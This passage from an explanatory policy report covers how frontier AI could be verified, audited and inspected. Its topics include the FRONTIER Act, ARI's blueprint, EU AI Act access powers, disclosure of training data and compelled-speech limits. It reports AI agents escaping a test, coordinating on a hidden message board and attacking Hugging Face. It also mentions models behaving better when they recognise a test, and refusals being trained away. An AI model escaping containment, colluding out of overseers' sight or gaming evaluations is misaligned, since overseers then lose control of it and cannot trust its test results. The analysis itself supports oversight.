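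Supporters of private verifiers value their flexibility most. A verifier can update its tests as models improve, whereas a test written into a statute stays the same until Congress changes it. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the FRONTIER Act for not fixing one testing method in law. King adds that private firms could attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from AI safety institutes. They could probably also pay more than the civil service, and the developers would bear the cost.

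Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making verification voluntary. The government would authorise several competing private bodies, and a developer could opt in to one and show that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over customers' misuse of its models.

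Suppose a criminal uses Heron to defraud pensioners, who then sue Heron's maker for negligence. The maker could rely on the protection only if it were certified. The pensioners could still sue the criminal. The protection would not apply if Heron deleted a customer's files without anyone misusing it. It also would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that several private approaches should compete. But his bargain attracts only companies that worry about being sued. A developer that expected to win its cases, or didn't think certification was worth it, would not take part. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by making verification compulsory for the largest developers. It gives verifiers a great deal of protection from lawsuits but gives developers none.

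### The developer pays its judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer picks its IVO and pays it. King expects competition to keep standards high because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That may be true, but developers may also avoid strict verifiers, so an IVO that finds many faults could lose the contract to one that finds few. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

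The bill does penalise leniency heavily. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs good reason to document the problems they find.

However, catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep a clean record for years. If its client had a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, the verifier would have about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one. The under secretary could catch some leniency sooner by ordering a second assessment to check the first.

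Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, would also report every year on the IVO market. It would count the licensed firms, assess whether they could meet demand and identify threats to their independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, quite possibly before any IVO had finished an assessment.

The bill sets firmer conflict-of-interest rules for the middle tier's auditors than for IVOs. An auditor and its client may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. The bill leaves the details of the rules for IVOs to the under secretary.

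Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers. The July text makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and the victim must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion of property in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier. Without some immunity, few firms might enter a business in which one mistake could bankrupt them. For this reason, ARI accepts limited protection at first, but it warns against "a robust IVO market that enjoys immunity from its own negligent conduct".

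Employees of a private verifier who thought its assessments were too lenient would have trouble reporting this. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public could confidentially report critical safety incidents, but a lenient assessment would not count as one.

The market would also be tiny. Suppose five developers each pay the same fee. One IVO could serve all five and earn a fifth of its income from each, but then it would have no competitor. If two IVOs shared the five, one would have at most two clients, and losing one would cost it at least half its income from this work.

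A voluntary scheme will soon show who is available to do such work. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be hired. The federal government does not license these auditors, so each company has to judge for itself which ones are competent.

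### Examiners first, verifiers later

ARI's blueprint starts with government examiners because, in its view, no healthy IVO market exists yet. Private firms would join in three phases.

| Phase | Who checks that the developer follows its framework | Who chooses the IVO |
|---|---|---|
| One | Government examiners | There is none |
| Two | Government examiners and one IVO | The developer |
| Three | Two IVOs, with government examiners still doing a share of the work | The developer chooses one and the government the other |

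The phases apply separately to each of the five types of risk ARI lists: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Cyber testing might reach the third phase while government examiners still did all the testing for manipulation. An official such as the Secretary of Commerce would have to certify, against fixed criteria, that enough capable IVOs existed before testing shifted to them. If the market never developed, government examiners would continue testing.

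ARI expects the government to run short of examiners' time before expertise, so it would let private firms check whether a developer follows its own framework. The government would always decide whether the framework itself meets federal standards. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets an independent verification organization (IVO) judge whether a company's precautions are adequate.

ARI's division of labour is better. A private firm can measure how much Heron helps someone make a pathogen, but how much help the public should tolerate is a political decision. Officials who decide badly have to answer to Congress, while a private verifier answers mainly to its client and the office that licenses it.

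ARI would also change how IVOs are paid. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the fund would pay the IVOs. The regulator would cap the share of an IVO's income from any one developer and make developers change verifiers periodically. If two examinations of the same company disagreed markedly, the regulator would investigate why.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested remedies of this kind in an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI assessment is harder to recheck, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a safeguard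 is good enough, but the payment rules could work in much the same way.

The blueprint's weak point is its first phase, in which the government would have to build a skilled testing service before any private firm could share the work. The government has only a small testing service now.

### Money and staff

CAISI reportedly has a budget of about $15 million a year. If it spent all of that on examining five frontier laboratories, it would have $3 million for each. It has also lost experienced people, including Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, who had both left by late July 2026.

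The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have expanded CAISI's role and authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029, far more than its existing funding. CAISI would have tested frontier systems and administered the auditing and verification regime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Congress would still have had to appropriate the authorised money. Even the full $100 million is about 3% of the minimum that a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI in an average year.

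The July bill dropped these provisions and does not mention CAISI. A single line in its definitions creates the new under secretary, specifying only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the person. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes no provision for an office, a budget or special hiring powers. The bill lets the under secretary charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of registration.

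The under secretary would still have heavy duties. Within 180 days, the under secretary would have to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. In the same period, the office would also have to set up confidential reporting systems while hiring its first staff. Any delay in the licensing rules would postpone the first licence, and with it the developers' duty to hire an IVO.

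A government that uses private verifiers still needs its own experts to judge whether an IVO's proposed tests are adequate and to notice when its reports are too lenient. An office without its own testers would have to rely on the firms it was supposed to supervise. King, who supports the bill, wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI as a source of shared testing methods, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

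Capacity matters at least as much when officials do the testing. Khan concludes that the compulsory, time-limited evaluation in OpenAI's plan would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with their releases. One solution is to charge developers a fee to pay for government examiners. Drug companies already fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's review work this way, but they do not choose their reviewers.

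### A Commerce office, a commission or a department

The June draft, the SAFE AI Act and both versions of the FRONTIER Act would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. CAISI is already there, so this is probably the quickest option. But the department's main purpose is to promote American business, and it might hesitate to hold back a successful export industry. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because its job of promoting nuclear power conflicted with its job of regulating it.

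A Commerce office would also be close to the president. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could appoint the under secretary for AI security without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before issuing an emergency order, but could ignore the under secretary's technical advice, whether it was to stop a model or to leave it alone.

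The bill partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general sue developers that break the rules and opt in to receive IVO reports. Trahan's office defended a similar arrangement in the June draft by saying it meant the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

An independent commission would give the White House less control over the regulator. Bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission have several members with fixed terms, usually drawn from both parties. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent oversight body for AI in 2023. A commission could resist pressure to favour or punish a particular company, which is a concern after the negotiations of summer 2026. But its members would need time to reach decisions, and recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened commissioners' legal protections against dismissal by the president.

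The Ban Superintelligence Act would create a cabinet department instead. Its secretary would have more status than an under secretary and more influence in budget negotiations, but the president could fire the secretary at will. The department would also take longer to build. The Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003, absorbed 22 existing agencies and offices, while a Department of Artificial Intelligence would have few to absorb.

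ARI leaves the choice open and suggests that the examiners could work in a single body with the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. This would separate the testers from the officials who license verifiers and give orders. Congress could build the testing service now and move the legal powers from Commerce to a commission later, without recruiting the testers again.

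## Obtaining test results, training data sources and access to models

A regulator with good testers still needs legal power to obtain evidence. If Heron's maker reports that its biology tests went well, officials may want to read the results, question the staff who ran the tests or try the model themselves. Their options range from requiring companies to publish reports without being asked to getting direct access to a model's weights.

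| Tool | Example and status in December 2026 | Trigger | What the company provides | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | California's S.B. 53, in force | Release of a new frontier model | A summary of its risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Registration | New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer | Identifying details | Civil fines |
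| Written demand | EU AI Act, Article 91, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission needs information to check compliance | Documentation, including test results | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Subpoena | Demands by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in force | A suspected unfair or deceptive practice | Documents and written answers | A court order, then punishment for contempt |
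| Interview under oath | The same FTC power | The same | Spoken answers from staff | The same, plus prosecution for lying |
| Entry to premises | EU AI Act, Article 75a, in force | Supervision of certain AI systems | Records, explanations and access to offices | Fines and daily penalties |
| Access to the model | EU AI Act, Article 92, enforceable since August 2026 | Documents fall short, or the model may pose a systemic risk | Use of the model, its source code or its weights | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

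### Reports and registers

A regulator spends almost nothing to collect public reports, but the company writes them and chooses which findings to stress. California and New York also require confidential summaries of risk. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these summaries leave out the underlying evaluation data, and that neither state's law provides for independent verification. The fines are also small for a large developer, since a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

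Officials can use a registry to see which models exist and who is responsible for them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that developers would have to join before deploying a frontier model. Each entry would list the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the amount, type and provenance of its training data, and the results of the company's own evaluations. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Registration would not be a licence, because models would not have to meet any standard.

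The proposal would enforce registration by fining developers a percentage of turnover and by requiring businesses to check that any frontier model they use is registered. If Heron's maker failed to register, a bank could not lawfully use Heron in its customer service, and the maker would start losing sales before any case reached court. No US law goes this far. New York's register will identify developers but, as Kwon and Casper note, will not show which systems they run internally.

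### Written demands and sworn answers

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, which carries the AI Act's text as of July 2026, the Commission may write to the developer of a general-purpose model to request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep and anything else needed to check compliance. For the largest models, that documentation covers how the company tested the model and what it found. The letter must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they write. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system.

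The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. The requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and focused on systemic risk, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which the lawyer Mätzler considers misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Article 91 obliges the developer to supply the information. If the August letters were sent under Article 91, as letters to model developers normally would be, a company that declined to answer because of the title could be fined.

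Optional requests do exist elsewhere in the Act. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to give the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chat app from Heron's maker. *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* (ai-act-law.eu) lets the AI Office choose between a simple request and a binding decision. The company may ignore a simple request but must not answer it falsely, and it can challenge a binding decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

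ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments* sets out the fines for these systems. According to the tiers listed by the compliance site Agent Liability EU, a company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a binding decision, but only up to 1% for giving a misleading answer. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fines are €300 million and €100 million. The lower fine for misleading answers is odd, because officials notice a refusal at once but may never discover a lie. The rule for general-purpose models is better, with a 3% ceiling for both.

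US officials can already issue subpoenas to AI companies, but only under laws written for other purposes. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from a company it suspects of deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a demand of about 20 pages that included questions about the sources of its training data. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order it to, and the company is in contempt only if it defies that order.

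Interviews help most when the documents are ambiguous. Suppose a spreadsheet shows that Heron's maker stopped a five-day biology test after two days. The engineer who ran the test can explain whether it was stopped because the software crashed or because a manager disliked the early results, and is less likely to distort the answer if lying is a crime. The AI Office can also question staff during an inspection and record their answers, but Article 75a does not require staff to answer under oath.

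### Entry to premises

An inspection is useful when officials suspect that a company is holding documents back or might destroy them. Under Article 75a, the AI Office's inspectors may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms and files while they work. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. In countries that require a court's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law.

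A company that refuses entry faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, on top of any fine. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. That would be a lot to pay to protect documents that are merely embarrassing, but a company might pay it for a few weeks to delay the discovery of a serious breach. The AI Office can at least order the company to keep its records in the meantime.

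The larger weakness is that inspectors may enter only premises in the EU, while most frontier developers do their research in the US. Inspectors visiting Heron's maker might reach only a sales office in Dublin, although the AI Office can inspect remotely. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office's exclusive authority has exceptions, such as AI in products with their own EU safety rules and systems for policing, border control and the courts. Article 75a is also limited to systems, so officials have to use Articles 91 and 92 to examine the underlying model.

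In the US, the Ban Superintelligence Act would go much further by letting officials access permit holders' infrastructure without prior suspicion. Wilkins reports that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and that individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten. Penalties on individuals may work where a fine on the company would not. But a department with access to every laboratory's systems would be an attractive target for spies, so it would need security at least as good as the laboratories' own.

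The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would have a similar view from inside the companies. Both texts are only proposals.

### Source code, weights and the scientific panel

According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, national authorities in the EU have full access to the maker's documentation for a high-risk system and to the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as they need this for their work. They may see the source code only if they give reasons, need the code to judge whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements, and have either exhausted tests and audits that use the maker's data and documents or found them insufficient.

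Suppose an authority suspects that a program for screening job applicants marks down older ones. It would first read the documentation and look at the ages in the training data. It could then submit pairs of CVs that differ only in date of birth. If the scores differed and nothing in the data explained why, it could ask for the code. The code might still explain little, because a trained model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which Article 74 does not mention.

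An older EU regulation on product checks may be more useful. It lets authorities buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. An official could sign up as an ordinary customer and submit the test CVs without the company knowing. The duties for high-risk systems that these checks would enforce do not apply yet.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the company's answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. Under Article 92, the Office can obtain source code without meeting the two conditions in Article 74.

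The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets officials request access to a model through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses, or access to its source code, its weights and the servers that run it. They may inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and may request every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation.

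The level of access can change a test's result. Suppose officials ask Heron through the API how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and it refuses. They cannot tell whether Heron is unable to give instructions or its safeguards are blocking them. With the weights, they can retrain a copy of Heron to stop refusing and then ask again. If the copy gives good instructions, the danger depends on how well Heron's safeguards work and how well the company protects the weights.

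The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could see the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

The Commission may hire outside experts for this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The company under evaluation may object to an expert. These rules are stricter than letting developers choose their own verifiers, but they could rule out many of the people who know the models best.

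Outside scientists can prompt the AI Office to act. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the criteria for systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). The alert must give facts and reasons. At least a simple majority of the members must support it, according to EUR-Lex, which means at least 31 votes if every seat is filled.

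The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and must either act on it or close it without acting, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and a request for more information makes it incomplete again, so the decision can take longer. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company on the panel's behalf.

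No US law gives officials comparable access to models. The closest bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, the older Senate bill that would start with a testing programme. It would let officials request a model's code, training data and weights, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. Kwon and Casper point out that officials would already have to know which company to ask, and that the penalties would not apply to a system that a company used only internally.

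### Where the training data came from

Rules on training data differ mainly in how much detail they require. Under the least demanding, a company has to name the datasets it used. The most demanding would require it to record each work's title and author, the source and date of its copy, and any licence.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the company discloses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | In force; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Main datasets, the most heavily copied websites, use of customer and synthetic data | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
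| California's AB 2013 | In force since January 2026 | A high-level summary of the datasets | None of its own; officials could try the state's unfair competition law |
| CLEAR Act | US Senate bill of February 2026 | A summary of all copyrighted works used, filed before release | Civil penalties |

The European Commission requires the EU summary from every developer of a general-purpose model. Under its July 2025 template, developers name the large public datasets they used and the websites from which they copied the most. A big company lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while a small one lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers also report how much text they used by choosing one of three boxes, but one box covers everything from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A newspaper could probably tell from such a summary whether a company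 had copied its site heavily, but a novelist could not find out whether her book was included.

AB 2013 requires companies to disclose who owns their training datasets or where they came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the company bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. xAI has challenged the law in court on constitutional and trade-secret grounds.

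Only the CLEAR Act would require developers to disclose individual works. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators’ Work* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) says that developers would have to send the Register of Copyrights a "sufficiently detailed summary" of every copyrighted work in a model's training data. The Copyright Office would publish these notices in a database, and the duty would also apply to models already on sale.

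How much a company must disclose depends on what counts as "sufficiently detailed". Copyright protects almost everything people write from the moment they write it, so most web pages would count as copyrighted works. If a company trained on 10 trillion tokens from web pages averaging 1,000 tokens each, a record of every work would have 10 billion entries.

Such records are feasible for books. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. The company later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and lawyers compiled a list of roughly 480,000 eligible works. They could do this because the books had standard identifying numbers and registered copyrights, which blog posts and forum comments lack.

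The full provenance of web text may be impossible to reconstruct. The same article can appear on dozens of sites, and a company that removes duplicates keeps one copy, perhaps from a site that stole it. Public datasets often pass through several hands before a developer downloads them. When Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, they found that popular hosting sites left out the licence over 70% of the time and often gave the wrong one.

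Synthetic data makes the problem worse. If an older model, possibly another company's, wrote part of Heron's training text, that text depends on everything the older model learned from. Nobody can identify the sources from Heron's weights either, because training blends the influence of all the documents. A law that applies to existing models, as the CLEAR Act would, may require records that nobody kept. Requiring records from now on would be much easier, since the software that copies a web page already has the address and the time.

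Officials can check a summary even if they cannot reconstruct every source. For example, they can estimate how much data a model processed from the number of operations used to train it. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) that the model uses. If Heron uses 500 billion parameters and its training took 10²⁶ operations, it must have processed about 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹¹), or 33 trillion, tokens. If the listed sources add up to only 15 trillion, the company either went through the data more than twice or left something out, and officials could find out which from its training logs.

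Officials with access to the data itself can draw documents at random and check whether each one came from a listed source. If an undisclosed source supplied 5% of the documents, a sample of 100 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Officials would need to draw about 3,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding a source that supplied one in 1,000.

Officials can also use outside evidence. Website owners can often see from their logs when a company's software copied their pages. A model that recites long passages from a book was almost certainly trained on the text, although a model that cannot recite them may have been trained on it too. To find data that the company kept on separate servers and never mentioned, officials would need purchase records, an inspection or a whistleblower.

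### Selective reporting of tests

A company can mislead officials about its tests without reporting any false numbers. Suppose the maker of the model Heron has promised extra safeguards if it can answer half the questions on a biology test, and Heron's true rate is exactly half. On a test of 100 questions, chance moves the score by about five points either way. If the company runs ten such tests and reports only the lowest score, that score will typically be about 42%, which makes Heron appear safely below the threshold.

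The number of attempts also matters. If Heron succeeds at a dangerous task on one try in ten, a report can accurately give its success rate as 10%, but a criminal who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A company can also test an earlier version of the model, leave out a tool that users will have, or make little effort to bring out an ability it would rather not find.

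AI companies have already reported commercial scores selectively. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Testing many versions and publishing only the best score makes a model look better than it is, in the same way that reporting only the lowest danger score makes it look safer.

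Complete records let a drug regulator see trials that were never published. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the results that companies had given the US Food and Drug Administration. In the published papers, 94% of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51% of all 74 trials in the agency's files. The agency knew about the unpublished trials because companies had to tell it about their studies in advance and submit the results.

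The same approach would work for AI. A developer could file its test plan before testing and number every run, including abandoned ones. For each run, the raw records would show the exact model version, its instructions and tools, the number of attempts, every answer and the scoring method. They might also show signs that the model had recognised the test and was behaving unusually well.

Fuller records can completely change the account of an event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that the first account described a single system straying while pursuing its test objective. A month later, OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research showed instead that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they were not supposed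 to have, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see evidence of this kind.

Raw records can fill millions of pages, and some are dangerous to copy, such as a transcript in which Heron explains how to grow a pathogen. Examiners could read the most dangerous material on the company's own secure systems. Records also cover only the tests that the company chose to run, so officials would still have to decide which tests to require.

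### Monitoring after release and inside the company

A model's risks can change after officials examine it, as the company retrains it or connects it to new tools. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks do not equip regulators to oversee AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little human supervision. A registry entry updated twice a year would have the same weakness.

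The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their makers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The July 2026 regulation also provides for companies to share information with the Commission in real time or close to it. The Commission would decide how this sharing worked and how long it lasted.

Another option is to station evaluators inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this for frontier developers, and Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. The AI Office is also considering "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models and has asked experts for their views, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it.

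Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to monitor. With a public product, users complain, researchers run their own tests and journalists investigate. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, even though these models often have weaker safeguards and more access to the company's systems. Regulators can demand information only once they know where to look, but they need information to know that.

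It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act applies to models that companies use only internally. The Act does not count a model as general-purpose while its maker uses it for research, development or prototyping before release, and Huxiu argues that this could exempt escaped test models like OpenAI's from the main duties. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly, because it also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use and fully exempts only those built solely for scientific research. Both readings are plausible. A model that writes a company's production software every day seems closer to use than to research, but no court has decided how to separate the two.

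California's law explicitly covers companies' internal use of their models. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from this use, normally every three months. But Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define some of its key terms, such as "extensively", which describes how much a company must use a model internally before certain duties apply. A model could also change a great deal between summaries.

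ARI proposes closer monitoring of one internal use, the automation of AI research. Its blueprint borrows from the rules for companies listed on US stock markets, which must report every quarter and announce important events within days. Each developer would file a confidential quarterly report on how much of its research is done by AI, and another within four business days of discovering a major change. A public summary would include only the information on safety and oversight.

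The reports would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for work AI does on its own. Companies' own estimates of how many hours of researchers' work AI had replaced would only supplement these figures. Developers would also report what share of the AI's output a person had examined.

A regulator could learn a good deal from that last figure. Suppose Heron makes 10,000 changes a week to its maker's research software, and engineers review 2% of them at random. If ten of the 10,000 were harmful, there would be about an 82% chance that the engineers saw none of them. ARI would also ask whether people can step in before the company uses the AI's work, and whether the work arrives too fast for them to assess it properly.

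A developer would face penalties for knowingly filing false reports or failing to keep the required records, but not simply for filing a truthful report, even an alarming one. If a report raised concerns, the regulator could examine the company's internal records or send an accredited private verifier to do so. Protecting truthful reports is sensible because a company that expected punishment for disclosing fast automation would have a reason to measure it badly.

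## Legal limits on compelled disclosure and inspection

A company that receives a demand for its test results can challenge it in court. In the United States, it can rely on three amendments to the Constitution. The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak, the Fourth limits searches, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes, which can include trade secrets. None of them stops an AI regulator from gathering evidence, but a badly drafted demand can fail under any of them.

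### Compelled speech

The First Amendment covers companies as well as people, and it protects silence as well as speech. A law that makes a developer publish information about its model therefore needs a justification. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a judge might apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
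- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, the most lenient, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer. He advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs.

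In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court refused to apply this test to a California law that required anti-abortion clinics to tell patients that the state offered free or cheap abortions. The notice was accurate, but it concerned a highly controversial subject and described the state's services rather than the clinics' own. Lower courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes. For example, they blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. Scientists also disagree about how much AI models help people make biological weapons, so a law that required Heron's maker to post a warning about this could fail for the same reason.

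Four recent cases from the federal courts covering the western states come closer to what an AI regulator would do.

| Law and case | Who receives the information | What the company must provide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's child-safety reports (*NetChoice v. Bonta*, 2024) | State officials, in confidence | Its view of how its service might harm children | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
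| California's social media reports (*X Corp. v. Bonta*, 2024) | State officials, who publish them | How it defines and moderates hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Blocked under strict scrutiny |
| Oregon's drug price reports (*PhRMA v. Stolfi*, 2025) | State officials, who publish them except for most trade secrets | Costs, profits and reasons for a price increase | Upheld under intermediate scrutiny |
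| California's AB 2013 (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026) | The public | A summary of its training data | In force while xAI appeals |

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for these states, ruled against the child-safety reports even though they were confidential, because they made businesses give opinions on a contested subject. It objected to the social media reports for the same reason. Oregon's law also required an explanation, but it concerned a company's own pricing decisions.

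Even so, a requirement to report to an agency is probably legally safer than a requirement to address the public. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Koh (2025) noted that thousands of ordinary rules require reports to the government, such as tax returns and notices of faulty medical devices. She would apply strict scrutiny to such a rule only if it forced a company to make a political or ideological statement, but she did not have to settle the point because Oregon's law survived either way. Judge Carlos Bea dissented, arguing that the duty to explain prices compelled non-commercial speech.

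The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its view (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). In a brief supporting the companies, xAI warns that if Oregon wins, a state could demand anything it thinks consumers might find interesting (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*).

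An AI regulator can reduce the risk of violating the First Amendment by asking companies for facts and leaving opinions to its own scientists. For example, it could ask how many of the 100 biology questions Heron answered correctly, rather than whether Heron's benefits justify its risks to society, which is a matter of opinion and public controversy. The regulator can also publish the facts itself instead of making the company do so. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money reached charity, but said the state could publish the fundraisers' financial filings.

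California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess catastrophic risk, which involves judgement. The state could argue that each company is describing its own policy. In *X Corp.* the court suggested that a law could require platforms to disclose their existing moderation policies. But S.B. 53 also defines catastrophic risk, and a challenger would argue that this makes companies adopt the state's view of which dangers matter. That argument seems weaker here than it was for hate speech, because a death toll is easier to define than racism or misinformation.

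### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and posted a limited summary of its training data the next day. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

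Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He chose intermediate scrutiny over the lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has applied that test only to misleading advertising. He found it too early to decide whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

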